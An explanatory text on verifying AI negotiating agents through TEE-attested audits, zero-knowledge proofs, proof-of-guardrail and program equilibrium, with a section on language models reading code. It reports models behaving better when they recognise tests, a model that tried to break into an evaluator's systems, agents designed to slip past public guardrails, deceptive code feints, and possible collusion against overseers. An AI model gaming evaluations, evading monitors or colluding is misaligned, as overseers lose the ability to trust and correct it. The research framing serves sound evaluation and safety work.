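A test might show the buyer's agent how a model tends to bargain, which the agent can't learn just from knowing which model wrote a quote. Suppose an auditor puts the supplier's model through 500 practice negotiations, tells it the buyer's price ceiling in half of them, and finds that prices are no higher in that half. This would reassure the buyer if it could believe the result, but a supplier that only announced the result could have invented it, or could have tested one model and then negotiated with another. Several published systems therefore sign a record that ties the result to a particular model and test, and some also tie the model's later replies to that record.

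A supplier can instead put its agent behind a guardrail, a program that checks the agent's messages and blocks those that break a rule. The supplier then has to prove that the guardrail was in place when the agent wrote its quote.

### Attestable Audits

The supplier wants to keep the model's weights secret, and the auditor wants to keep the test questions secret because the supplier could train the model on them. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-stage design in which both sides send their material in encrypted form to a TEE, after each has used remote attestation to check what software the TEE is running.

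1. *Prepare.* If the model is too big for the audit machine, a TEE makes a quantised copy and signs the hashes of the original and the copy, as evidence that one came from the other.
2. *Audit.* A fresh TEE receives the model from its developer and the test code and data from the auditor. It runs the test in a sandbox, a sealed-off area from which neither the test code nor the model can tamper with the measurements. It then signs an attestation that links the hashes of the model and the test to a single overall result, and publishes it in a public log.
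3. *Serve.* Another TEE fetches these attestations from the log, loads the model and shuts down if the model's hash doesn't match. A user sends it an encrypted prompt and gets back a reply with a new attestation.

That last attestation binds together everything the user needs:

$$A=\mathrm{Sign}_{k}\big(m,\;H(M),\;p,\;x,\;R\big),$$

where $k$ is the hardware's signing key, $m$ the measurement of the serving software, $M$ the model, $p$ the prompt, $x$ the reply and $R$ the audit result. If the supplier's agent ran in this way, the buyer's agent could check that the quote of 46 dollars came from a model with a known result on a known test. If the model overcharged all the same, the buyer could show the attestation to a regulator as evidence that the audit had missed something.

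Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves with Llama-3.1-8B, quantised to 4 bits to save memory. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering exam questions (MMLU), article summaries and attempts to provoke toxic replies. For comparison, they ran the same 4-bit model on two machines without a TEE, and a 16-bit version on a GPU.

| Machine | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | MMLU score |
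|---|---|---|---|
| TEE, four processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| No TEE, four cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No TEE, eight cores, same hourly price as the TEE | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| GPU, no TEE | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

Per token, the audited service cost about 48 times as much as the GPU and was about 110 times slower. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times is lower because it compares the GPU with an ordinary processor outside any TEE. Most of the extra cost comes from not using a GPU, and the TEE itself roughly doubles the cost. A 300-token reply would cost less than two cents but take nearly three minutes at 1.84 tokens a second, a delay that is tolerable for a contract negotiation but not for a chatbot. Schnabl and colleagues expect that running the service on GPUs with a confidential mode could cut the overhead to about five times.

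The attested result may not apply to the model the developer serves. The design lets the developer audit the quantised copy but serve the original, on the grounds that the copy approximates it. In the prototype, the two versions' MMLU scores differed by 7.5 points, partly because the two runs also allowed different lengths of text. Since quantising can change a model's behaviour, a buyer would want to know which version the auditor tested.

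The audit also covers the model only under the auditor's prompts, but in a negotiation the supplier writes the system prompt. A model that ignores a disclosed ceiling when the auditor's prompt asks it to bargain fairly may well use the ceiling when the supplier's prompt asks for the best possible price. The buyer's agent would need the audit to include the supplier's prompt, or would have to read the prompt and judge how much difference it makes.

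### Attested properties of models

A TEE can certify several facts about a model, including its test score. *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) proposed replacing the unverified statements in a model card with attested ones. The system covers a model's accuracy, its fairness between groups, its resistance to inputs designed to fool it, and the make-up of its training data. For each property, a short program called a measurer runs inside a TEE, hashes its inputs, computes the property and has the hardware sign the result.

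The buyer's agent then has to know what the measurer does. A supplier could write a measurer called "fairness to buyers" that always reports 100 per cent, and the hardware would sign its output. *Laminator* therefore relies on an outside endorser to certify which measurer is valid for which property. Other outside parties can certify that a test set suits its purpose, which no computation inside the TEE can establish.

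Duddu and colleagues tried the system only on small classifiers, the largest with 14.7 million weights, for tasks such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative. Attesting a model's accuracy added at most 0.35 per cent to the time the test took.

*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to language models running on Intel's TDX and an NVIDIA H100. A full attested MMLU run on Llama-3.1-8B took just under eight minutes, including about 12 seconds for hashing and attestation. The comparison machine also ran inside a TEE, so the 12 seconds don't include any slowdown from the TEE itself.

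Large data sets need extra care because they don't fit in the TEE's protected memory. If the records stay on an ordinary disk, the machine's operator could swap one after the system has hashed it and before the system uses it. *PAL\*M* hashes each record as it reads it. Programs often read records in random order, which would change an ordinary running hash, so the system multiplies the hashes together instead:

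$$\prod_i h(d_i\,\|\,i)\pmod q.$$

Here $d_i$ is the record at position $i$, $h$ turns it into a large number and $q$ is a large prime. The product is the same in any order, and including $i$ exposes an operator who serves one record in place of another. With the data on disk, attestation added about a minute to the MMLU run.

*PAL\*M* can also attest that a fine-tuned model came from a given model and data set, and that a reply came from a given model after a given conversation. Verifiers can chain these statements. For example, a supplier could show that it fine-tuned a public model on a certain data set, that the resulting model reached a certain score, and that this same model wrote the quote. For Llama, most of the time needed to attest replies goes to hashing the model's 15 gigabytes of weights, which takes about 27 seconds. Attesting a 50-prompt session added 29 seconds in total, so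 attesting a whole negotiation once takes only slightly longer than attesting a single message.

Chantasantitam and colleagues used an automated proof tool to check that a dishonest operator can't forge or replay these attestations through software. But the check excludes physical attacks, so a supplier that owns the machine and can extract its signing key could sign any score.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of test scores

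A zero-knowledge proof of a test score needs no trusted hardware, but until recently it was practical only for tiny models. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in which the developer proves separately that the model produced each output on a public test. Every proof includes the hash of the same secret weights. A language model needs a separate proof for every token, and one proof for a model with 250,000 weights took about 46 minutes and required a 219-gigabyte key.

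South and colleagues also suggested how a user could check that the provider is still using the tested model. The provider would answer at once and prove the reply afterwards, or only if the user challenges it. The proof must include the same hash as the test result, so a provider that had switched models would fail the challenge.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to models with billions of weights and adds a defence against training on the test. The auditor first decides what to measure and which scores are acceptable. The developer then commits to the model's weights. The auditor reveals the test texts only after that commitment, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit them.

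The standard score is the model's loss on the auditor's texts,

$$v=-\sum_{i}\log p_\theta(x_{i+1}\mid x_1,\ldots,x_i),$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ gives to the next token $x_{i+1}$ after reading the tokens before it. A low value means that the model finds the text likely. The auditor can choose texts in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, or compare the loss on two groups of texts to look for unequal treatment. In the example, the texts could be transcripts in which a seller learns the buyer's ceiling and leaves its price alone. The score would show how likely the model finds such conduct in conversations that somebody else wrote. It would not show what the model does over several rounds when it writes its own messages.

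For texts of 512 tokens, Liang and colleagues report proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking a proof takes less than half a second. These are estimates, made by adding up timings of separate operations on synthetic data, and nobody has yet timed a complete proof of a real model's score. At that rate, proving a smaller model's score on 500 short negotiations would take at least six to eight hours on one GPU, which an auditor could accept for a test it runs once per model. The proof covers a whole-number copy of the weights, so here too the tested model differs slightly from the one most developers would serve.

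### Proof-of-Guardrail

An audit looks at a model's past answers, and the supplier has to repeat it whenever the model changes. A guardrail checks each new message, whatever model wrote it. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, show how a supplier can prove that a guardrail ran without revealing the agent behind it. (Several of them work at Sahara AI.)

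The guardrail is part of a wrapper program whose code is public. When the wrapper starts in a TEE, the hardware measures it. The supplier then loads its private agent inside. The agent can reach a language model only through the wrapper, which applies the guardrail to its inputs, tool calls and outputs. For each reply, the hardware can sign the wrapper's measurement together with a hash of the user's message and the reply. The buyer's agent compares the measurement with one it computes from the public code. Loading a program after the measurement normally weakens attestation, but here it lets the supplier keep the agent's prompt and methods secret.

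Jin and colleagues tested the system with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that uses tools and answers messages online, with GPT-5.1 as its model. They tried three kinds of tampering.

- They changed a line of the guardrail's code, and the measurement no longer matched in any of 10 trials.
- They changed a byte of the attestation, and the signature failed in all 100 trials.
- They changed the agent's reply, and its hash no longer matched in all 100 trials.

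Running in a TEE made replies and guardrail checks 25 to 38 per cent slower. Producing an attestation took about 98 milliseconds, and checking it took about 5. The machine cost 19 cents an hour, 18.5 times the price of the small server that could run the agent without a TEE, mainly because the whole system has to fit in memory. A supplier that negotiates large orders could easily afford this.

Jin and colleagues used Llama Guard 3, a Meta model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, as a guardrail on a set of real conversations. It missed nearly half of the unsafe content (a recall of 0.54), and 41 per cent of the content it flagged was safe. An attestation would correctly show that the guardrail had run, even on the unsafe messages it missed. A second guardrail, which looks up an agent's factual claims on the web, caught 81 per cent of false claims but took about 20 seconds per reply.

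For this reason, Jin and colleagues say that nobody should interpret or advertise their system as "proof-of-safety". They add that because the guardrail's code is public, a malicious developer can study it and design an agent that gets past it, such as a financial news agent that shows a valid proof while misleading its readers. The private agent might also exploit a flaw in the wrapper, for instance to run its own commands inside the TEE. To reduce that risk, Jin and colleagues suggest letting the supplier load text such as prompts, but no code. They also want verifiers to insist on guardrails that the research community has tested and recommended, since most users can't judge a guardrail from its code.

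The attestation has other gaps. In the experiments, Llama Guard ran on an outside company's servers, so the verifier has to trust that company to have used the right model. In the version that Jin and colleagues put on Telegram, the attestation includes the reply but not the message it answered. A buyer's agent that received an attested "Yes, we can do that" would have no proof of what the supplier's agent had agreed to.

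Neither guardrail would do much for a buyer who has disclosed a ceiling. A quote of 49.90 dollars isn't toxic, and a web search can't reveal the supplier's lowest acceptable price. A guardrail could block messages that pass the ceiling to the sales department, as Omega's rules can, but it couldn't detect whether the ceiling had influenced a price, and neither could the buyer.

A guardrail is also less effective if the agent is good at hiding what it does. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracked the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving agent. They found that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

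### What a proven pass is worth

Duddu and colleagues observe that attestation guarantees "the computations done, not their correctness". If a supplier attests that it trained a model with a privacy-protecting method, for example, the method may still contain a bug. Similarly, cryptography can prevent a supplier from lying about its test score, but it can't fix a poor test. South and colleagues call a proven result "only as useful as the evaluation itself", and Liang and colleagues warn against reading their certificates as a broader guarantee of safety.

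#### Coverage

A test can only sample a model's behaviour. Suppose the supplier's model gets through 500 practice negotiations without once misusing the ceiling. A model that misuses it in 0.6 per cent of negotiations would still have about a one in twenty chance of doing so, because

$$(1-0.006)^{500}\approx 0.05.$$

A risk of that size hardly matters for a single order, but the calculation assumes that the practice negotiations resemble the real ones. If the auditor tested only small orders, a model that exploits buyers only on very large ones would pass every time.

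An overall score can also hide a pattern. South and colleagues mention facial recognition, where good average accuracy may hide much better results for white and male faces than for others. A supplier's agent might treat most buyers well but charge its newest customers the most they would pay, with little effect on its average score. Publishing every answer would let others look for such patterns, but it would also help competitors copy the model, so developers have a reason to prove only the overall score.

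#### Who chooses the test

A supplier that can choose its own test will choose one it passes. *Laminator* attests accuracy on data the supplier provides, so it needs outside certificates for that data. In *Attestable Audits*, the auditor and a regulator agree on the test beforehand, and the supplier never sees it. The buyer's agent doesn't see it either, so it has to trust the auditor and regulator to have written a good test.

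The supplier may also be able to repeat a test until it gets the result it wants, because scores vary by chance. On the three machines without a GPU, Schnabl and colleagues' 4-bit model scored 48.6, 51.4 and 52.6 per cent on the same benchmark, which they attribute to the random choice of tokens. With a pass mark of 50 per cent, one of those runs would have failed and two would have passed.

The effect on the buyer's beliefs can be large. Suppose an honest model always passes and a dishonest one passes one time in ten. A pass then multiplies the odds that the model is honest by 10. If the supplier can run the test 20 times and show only the best result, the dishonest model passes at least once with probability

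$$1-0.9^{20}\approx 0.88,$$

and the pass multiplies the odds by only 1.1, although the attestation is perfectly genuine. In *Attestable Audits* the supplier can't do this alone, because the auditor has to send its test to each new TEE and can count the attempts. Where the supplier runs the test by itself, the buyer's agent would need some other assurance that it has seen every result.

#### Models that cheat or recognise tests

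A model can also pass a test without having the quality the test is meant to measure. AISI describes a model given a cybersecurity task that a faulty set-up had made impossible. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. It did no damage, but if a model like this reached the scoring system during an attested test, the hardware would sign whatever score came out.

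A model may also behave well because it suspects it is being tested. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time, up from 72 per cent for its predecessor. The model disclosed this in only 2.3 per cent of interactions, down from 11 per cent.

Suspicion matters to a verifier only if it changes what the model does, and some early evidence suggests it can. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempts models to cheat. The model cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line had little effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 per cent of runs without it and 53 per cent with it. peralice did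 the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

If a supplier's model behaved like this with price ceilings, an auditor would underestimate how often it misuses them. For example, a model might misuse one ceiling in ten, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognised 80 per cent of the practice negotiations, the auditor would measure a misuse rate of only 2 per cent. An auditor who allowed no failures in 500 negotiations would almost certainly still catch it, but one who accepted a rate of 5 per cent would probably pass it.

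Attestation stops a supplier from showing the auditor one model and giving its customers another, because the hash in the test result has to match the hash in the reply. But attestation can't rule out a model that treats auditors and customers differently, since both would see the same hash. The supplier might not know that its model does this, and could pass on a misleading result in good faith. To find out, someone would have to test the model in ways it can't distinguish from real use, or examine its internals.

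## Commitments between agents that read each other's code

A test shows how a model behaved, but the model may behave differently in the next negotiation. An agent can avoid much of this uncertainty for a single decision by handing that decision to a short program and showing the other agent the code. If the code is simple enough, the other agent can work out what the program will do before either side acts. The program is then a binding commitment, because the agent's action depends on a rule it can no longer change. The study of such programs, called open-source game theory, consists mostly of theorems, and researchers have only recently tried its ideas on language models.

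### A game in which promises fail

Suppose the buyer has a forecast of next year's orders, the supplier has its production schedule, and each would benefit from seeing the other's data. At an agreed moment, each agent sends either the genuine data or a worthless file. Preparing the genuine data costs the sender 1,000 dollars, and receiving it is worth 3,000. The table gives each side's gain in thousands of dollars, with the buyer's first.

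| | Supplier sends genuine data | Supplier sends a worthless file |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer sends genuine data | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Buyer sends a worthless file | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which sending the genuine data is cooperating and sending the worthless file is defecting. If the supplier's agent cooperates, the buyer's agent gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If the supplier's agent defects, the buyer's agent gets 0 by defecting and loses 1 by cooperating. The buyer's agent therefore does better by defecting in either case, and so does the supplier's. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of choices that neither agent would gain by changing alone, even though both would get 2 instead of 0 if they both cooperated.

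Promises are not credible here, because an agent that promised to send the genuine data would still gain 1,000 dollars by breaking its word. Fear of retaliation might keep the two companies honest if they expected to deal again, but in the one-shot game they meet only once.

### Program equilibrium

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed what happens when each side submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the full text of the other as its input, and then outputs either "cooperate" or "defect". A program equilibrium is a pair of programs that neither side would gain by replacing. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, write the condition as

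$$U_i(\pi_i^*,\pi_{-i}^*)\;\ge\;U_i(\pi_i',\pi_{-i}^*),$$

where $\pi_i^*$ is the program of player $i$, $\pi_{-i}^*$ is the other player's program, $\pi_i'$ is any program that player $i$ could submit instead, and $U_i$ is player $i$'s payoff.

This resembles the condition for an ordinary Nash equilibrium, in which a player who switches to defecting can count on the other's action staying the same. Here, however, the other program reads the replacement and may respond to it.

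The simplest program that takes advantage of this is CliqueBot. It compares the other program's text with its own, cooperates if the two are identical, and defects otherwise. A standard programming technique called quining lets a program refer to its own full text. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) traces the idea to the economists J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee, who each described such a program before Tennenholtz did.

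If the buyer and the supplier both submit CliqueBot, the texts match, both programs cooperate, and each side gets 2. If the supplier submits a program that always defects, the buyer's CliqueBot finds a different text and defects, so the supplier gets 0. If the supplier's replacement program cooperates instead, the supplier gets −1. Any replacement therefore yields at most 0 instead of 2, so neither side has a reason to switch. The buyer's agent doesn't have to know anything about the supplier's intentions, because even a supplier that cares only about money would keep CliqueBot.

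The arrangement is very fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that if one side adds a comment to its copy, the other copy will defect against it, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. Two companies that wrote the program separately would almost certainly end up with different texts. Barasz and colleagues compare a population of such programs to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques". A programmer could add a list of other acceptable texts, but someone would have to choose them in advance. CliqueBot might work for two companies that have agreed on an exact text, but it is little use to agents that have had no prior contact.

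### Programs that look for a proof

A better program would respond to what the other program does, regardless of how that program is written. It could do this by searching for a mathematical proof that the other will cooperate. In a formal proof, every step follows from fixed axioms or earlier steps by fixed rules, so a computer can check the proof. Because a program's output follows from its code, one can prove statements about what the program will do.

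Barasz and colleagues call a program of this kind FairBot. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study a version with a limited search called DUPOC, short for "Defect Unless Proof Of Cooperation", which Duclaux and colleagues call DupocBot. DUPOC checks whether any text of up to $k$ characters is a valid proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds such a proof and defects otherwise.

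No program can exploit DupocBot, as long as the proof system proves only true statements. DupocBot cooperates only after finding a proof that the other program will cooperate, so it never sends genuine data in exchange for a worthless file.

The limit on how long a proof the program searches for can change whether it cooperates. Critch and colleagues illustrate this with the mirror-image program, CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. If CupodBot searches only texts of up to 10 characters, it cooperates even with a program that always defects, because proving that the program defects takes more than 10 characters. With a limit of a billion characters, CupodBot finds the proof and defects.

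#### The apparent circle

The outcome is harder to see when DupocBot meets a copy of itself. The buyer's copy and the supplier's copy will each cooperate only if they can prove that the other will. A proof would apparently have to show that the buyer's copy proves that the supplier's copy proves that the buyer's copy proves, and so on forever. No finite proof could contain such a chain, so it seems that both searches would fail and both programs would defect.

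If $k$ is large enough, both copies find a proof and cooperate. Critch and colleagues put this question to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, who discussed it in small groups for around five minutes. About 95 per cent expected the program to defect.

The explanation is a result that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let $C$ be the statement "both programs cooperate", and let $\Box C$ mean "there is a proof of $C$". Löb's theorem is

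$$\text{if the system proves }(\Box C\to C),\text{ then it proves } C.$$

A proof system generally can't prove that its own proofs are reliable, so it can't prove the condition "if there is a proof of $C$, then $C$ is true" for every statement. It can prove the condition for this particular $C$ from the code of the two programs. If a short enough proof of mutual cooperation exists, both programs will find it, and their code tells them to cooperate when they do.

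The theorem's proof avoids the endless chain by using a sentence that refers to itself. The following outline is from Critch and colleagues, adapted to the two programs.

1. Write a sentence $S$ that means "If $S$ has a proof, then both programs cooperate." Logicians have a standard method for constructing such sentences.
2. Suppose $S$ has a proof. Then the system can confirm that it has one. Together with what $S$ means, this gives a proof that both programs cooperate.
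3. The programs are searching for a proof of exactly this kind. They find it, and both cooperate.
4. Steps 2 and 3 show that if $S$ has a proof, then both programs cooperate. But this is just what $S$ means, so these steps amount to a proof of $S$.
5. Since $S$ now has a proof, both programs cooperate.

The argument relies only on what the programs' code makes them do if they find a proof, and doesn't assume that they cooperate. It is also finite, so it fits within the limit if $k$ is large enough.

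The same reasoning can't show that two DupocBots defect, because only CupodBot acts on proofs of defection. Two copies of CupodBot with a large enough limit find a proof that they will both defect, and so they do. CupodBot therefore does worse than DupocBot when it meets its own copy, even though it seems kinder because it never defects against a program that cooperates with it.

#### Strengths and costs

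Unlike CliqueBot, FairBot can cooperate with a version of itself written in another programming language, and even with some versions that start from different axioms. Critch and colleagues show that the result also holds when the programs act with some randomness. If each program looks for a proof that the other will cooperate with a probability of at least 90 per cent, and then cooperates with that probability itself, they will both cooperate at least 80 per cent of the time.

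If the supplier's program would cooperate, but its code is so tangled that DupocBot can't find a proof of this within the limit, DupocBot defects. Suppliers therefore have a reason to write simple code that makes cooperation easy to prove.

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone. Barasz and colleagues consider this wasteful because FairBot could have received 3 instead of 2 by defecting. They designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the other program defects against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself but defects against CooperateBot. The buyer might be pleased to have such an agent, but it would exploit a trusting supplier even if it reliably cooperated with careful ones.

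The proof searches may take far too long, because they go through possible texts in alphabetical order and the number of texts grows exponentially with their length. Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search. If both programs checked the known proof of mutual cooperation first, they would finish in a tiny fraction of a second. Critch and colleagues also conjecture that an ordinary computer could run two DupocBots with a smarter search, and ask how far the two could differ and still cooperate. Barasz and colleagues are more cautious about applications. They describe their set-up as artificial, mainly because it assumes a perfectly reliable exchange of code and possibly unmanageable amounts of computation.

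### Programs that run each other

A program can also determine what another will do by running it. The simplest such program runs the other with its own code as input and copies the result. But if both sides submit one, the buyer's program runs the supplier's, which runs the buyer's, and so on, so neither finishes.

One solution is to check how the other program treats a third program. TitForTatBot, one of the programs that Duclaux and colleagues study, cooperates if the other program would cooperate with CooperateBot. CooperateBot ignores its input, so the chain ends there. But a program can cooperate with CooperateBot and still defect against TitForTatBot. OBot, for example, cooperates only with programs that would cooperate even with a constant defector. CooperateBot meets this condition but TitForTatBot doesn't, so TitForTatBot cooperates with OBot and OBot defects.

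Caspar Oesterheld published a different solution in 2019. With a small probability $\varepsilon$, his program cooperates without looking at the other program. Otherwise it runs the other program and copies the result. If both sides submit this program, each simulation in the chain has a chance $\varepsilon$ of being the last, so the chain ends after $1/\varepsilon$ programs on average, or 20 when $\varepsilon=0.05$. The last program cooperates and all the others copy it, so both sides cooperate.

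In the data exchange, neither side would gain by replacing this program. Suppose the supplier submits one that cooperates with probability $q$. The buyer's program then cooperates with probability $\varepsilon+(1-\varepsilon)q$. Since genuine data is worth 3 to the supplier and costs 1 to prepare, the supplier's average payoff is

$$3\big(\varepsilon+(1-\varepsilon)q\big)-q\;=\;3\varepsilon+(2-3\varepsilon)q.$$

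If $\varepsilon$ is below two thirds, the supplier's average payoff is highest, at 2, when $q=1$. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, a supplier that always defected would average only 0.15. But the buyer's program isn't completely safe, because it cooperates with a constant defector 5 per cent of the time.

The two approaches can work together. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) pairs Oesterheld's program with proof-based programs. Löb's theorem explains why they can cooperate, because here too a proof that Oesterheld's program cooperates would make its conclusion true. The proof-based program would find the proof and cooperate, and Oesterheld's program would then cooperate too, either by chance or by copying its partner.

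Researchers disagree about which approach needs less computation. Oesterheld argued that simulation does, while Critch and colleagues think a proof search can be faster if it first looks for proofs that resolve the circular reasoning.

Neither approach has worked well on arbitrary code. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs by different people received each other's code before playing a Prisoner's Dilemma. Analyzing the code worked so badly that the top three programs ignored it and played at random. A successor tournament gave the programs a built-in, protected way to simulate one another.

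#### Too many equilibria

Tennenholtz proved that programs in two-player games can sustain mutual cooperation and any other achievable outcome that gives each side at least what it could guarantee for itself. Game theorists call results of this kind folk theorems. Glass reports that Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer showed in 2025 that simulation-based programs can't sustain all of these outcomes unless they share a source of random numbers. They also extended the approach to three or more players.

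The folk theorem is less helpful for setting the price of the parts. Any price between 40 and 50 dollars is better for both sides than no deal, so a pair of programs that trade only at 41 dollars can be an equilibrium, and so can a pair that trade only at 49. If the supplier's program trades only at 49 and the buyer's only at 41, they don't trade. Reading each other's code can make an agreement binding, but the two sides still have to choose a price. Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that programs like FairBot turn many games into a bargaining problem but don't solve it.

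### Checking the theory by machine

Arguments about programs that reason about each other are easy to get wrong, so Duclaux and colleagues rebuilt much of the theory in the proof-checking language Lean. The result has about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems and lemmas. AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of it over about two months, while the researchers designed the definitions and the main statements.

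#### DupocBot against CupodBot

One of the results settles what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot, a question Critch and colleagues had left open. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns one program into the other, which suggests that they should take opposite actions. But Critch and colleagues could only conjecture the answer, because they noticed that the swap doesn't extend to the proof checker, where the two words might play different roles.

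Duclaux and colleagues removed the difference by defining a proof system that treats the two actions alike. One of its axioms assigns the numbers 0 and 1 to "cooperate" and "defect" without specifying which is which. Swapping the two actions throughout a valid proof therefore gives another valid proof of the same length. Whenever DupocBot finds a proof that the other program cooperates, a mirrored CupodBot in the mirrored contest finds a proof that the other program defects. DupocBot and CupodBot therefore take opposite actions when they meet.

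That leaves two possibilities. DupocBot is unexploitable, so it can't cooperate while the other program defects. DupocBot therefore defects and CupodBot cooperates, whatever the limit on their searches. In the data exchange, a supplier that submitted CupodBot would lose $1,000 and a buyer that submitted DupocBot would gain $3,000. The theorem applies to this particular proof system, and other systems might treat the two actions differently.

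#### A misread program

Duclaux and colleagues also corrected a mistake that shows how easily a few lines of code can be misread. Critch and colleagues had described DIMCID, a program that defects if it can prove the statement "if I cooperate, the other program defects". In an exercise marked as easy, they said that DIMCID cooperates with CooperateBot. In fact, with a large enough limit, it defects against every program.

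DIMCID defects if it finds a proof of the statement "if I cooperate, the other program defects." In logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false, so DIMCID's defection would make the statement true whatever the other program does. By Löb's theorem, a proof of the statement therefore exists, and DIMCID finds it and defects. A buyer's agent that relied on the apparent meaning of the code would have wrongly expected a cautious but friendly partner.

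#### Eight programs and three groups of equilibria

Duclaux and colleagues then worked out which choices would be stable if both players had to pick from eight programs and could see each other's code in full. The programs were CooperateBot, DefectBot (which always defects), DupocBot, CupodBot, TitForTatBot, OBot, and two others that also work by simulation, DBot and EBot. Players could choose at random among several programs, and the payoffs were those of the data exchange.

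They found 21 extreme equilibria. These are the corner points of the sets that contain all the equilibria, and they form three separate groups.

| What the players submit | How often both cooperate | Average payoff to each |
|---|---|---|
| DupocBot at least one time in nine, otherwise programs that cooperate with it | Always | 2 |
| CooperateBot half the time, OBot a third, EBot a sixth | 11 times in 18 | 1.5 |
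| Programs that defect against each other, such as DefectBot | Never | 0 |

DupocBot is the only program that appears in every fully cooperative equilibrium. DefectBot could exploit a population made up only of CooperateBots, and OBot could exploit one made up only of TitForTatBots. None of the eight programs earns more against DupocBot than DupocBot itself does.

Reading each other's code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because mutual defection remains an equilibrium. If the supplier submits DefectBot, no program can earn the buyer more than 0, so a buyer that has also submitted DefectBot gains nothing by switching.

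The buyer's agent still has a good reason to submit DupocBot. In the table of outcomes that Duclaux and colleagues use for their main analysis, DupocBot does at least as well as DefectBot against every program except CooperateBot, against which it earns 2 instead of 3. Even if the supplier submits DefectBot, the buyer loses nothing by submitting DupocBot.

Duclaux and colleagues also simulated large populations in which programs with above-average payoffs become more common. Every population that started from a random mix of the eight programs ended in full cooperation. When they added two more programs, 97.5 per cent of populations did.

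Some of these results depend on an unsolved problem in logic. To predict another program's action, DupocBot may need to prove that the other's search for a proof will fail. Nobody knows in general whether such a proof fits within the same limit as the search, and the outcomes of DupocBot's contests with DBot and EBot depend on the answer. Duclaux and colleagues assumed in their main analysis that the proof doesn't fit. If it does, the fully cooperative equilibria remain, and 95.9 per cent of the simulated populations reach them.

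They proved the outcomes without running the searches, which they consider impractical to complete. Unlike the buyer, they worry that AI agents might use such cooperation to collude against the people overseeing them.

### Language models as readers of code

A language model can read ordinary code without searching for a formal proof, although it may misread the code. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) measured how often models read code correctly. Its SPARC benchmark contains 239 human-written Python strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The model reads a strategy's code and predicts whether the strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates.

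Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner first removed comments and disguised revealing class names. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was then right on 88.0 per cent of the strategies. When they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, its accuracy fell only to 84.2 per cent, so it was mostly following the logic rather than the names. Models made more mistakes with programs that use randomness. These models are from 2025, and current ones would probably do better.

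Even 88 per cent might be good enough for small stakes. If the buyer's agent cooperated whenever it judged that the supplier's program would, and was right 88 per cent of the time, its average payoff would be

$$0.88\times 2+0.12\times(-1)=1.64,$$

compared with 0 for mutual defection. But the strategies in SPARC came from a research library, and their authors weren't trying to mislead a language model. A supplier that understood the model's blind spots could write code to exploit them. SPARC also asks how a program treats an opponent that always cooperates. For a program equilibrium, the buyer's agent would have to predict how the supplier's program treats the buyer's own program, which may be much harder if that program is analysing the supplier's in turn.

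#### Agents with orders to deceive

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner next had two agents based on the language model Kimi K2 write Python programs that could read each other's code. In each of ten rounds, the programs played a game of ten moves against each other. Between rounds, each agent could study the other's last program and rewrite its own. The games were the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid and can take coins that belong to the other.

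Each agent was told either to maximise its score, to do so without deceiving or exploiting the other side, or to use deception where it helped. A second language model, GPT-4o, classified the tactics in their programs. The agents told to use deception tried most often to exploit weaknesses in the other's code. They were also the only ones that made much use of feints, which are pieces of code that appeared to be written mainly to mislead.

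The deceptive agents did not do substantially better than their opponents in either game. They and the pure score-maximisers took only moderate advantage of the cooperative agents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average scores to simulate which agents would spread through a population. In the Coin Game, the pure score-maximisers displaced both other types. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones.

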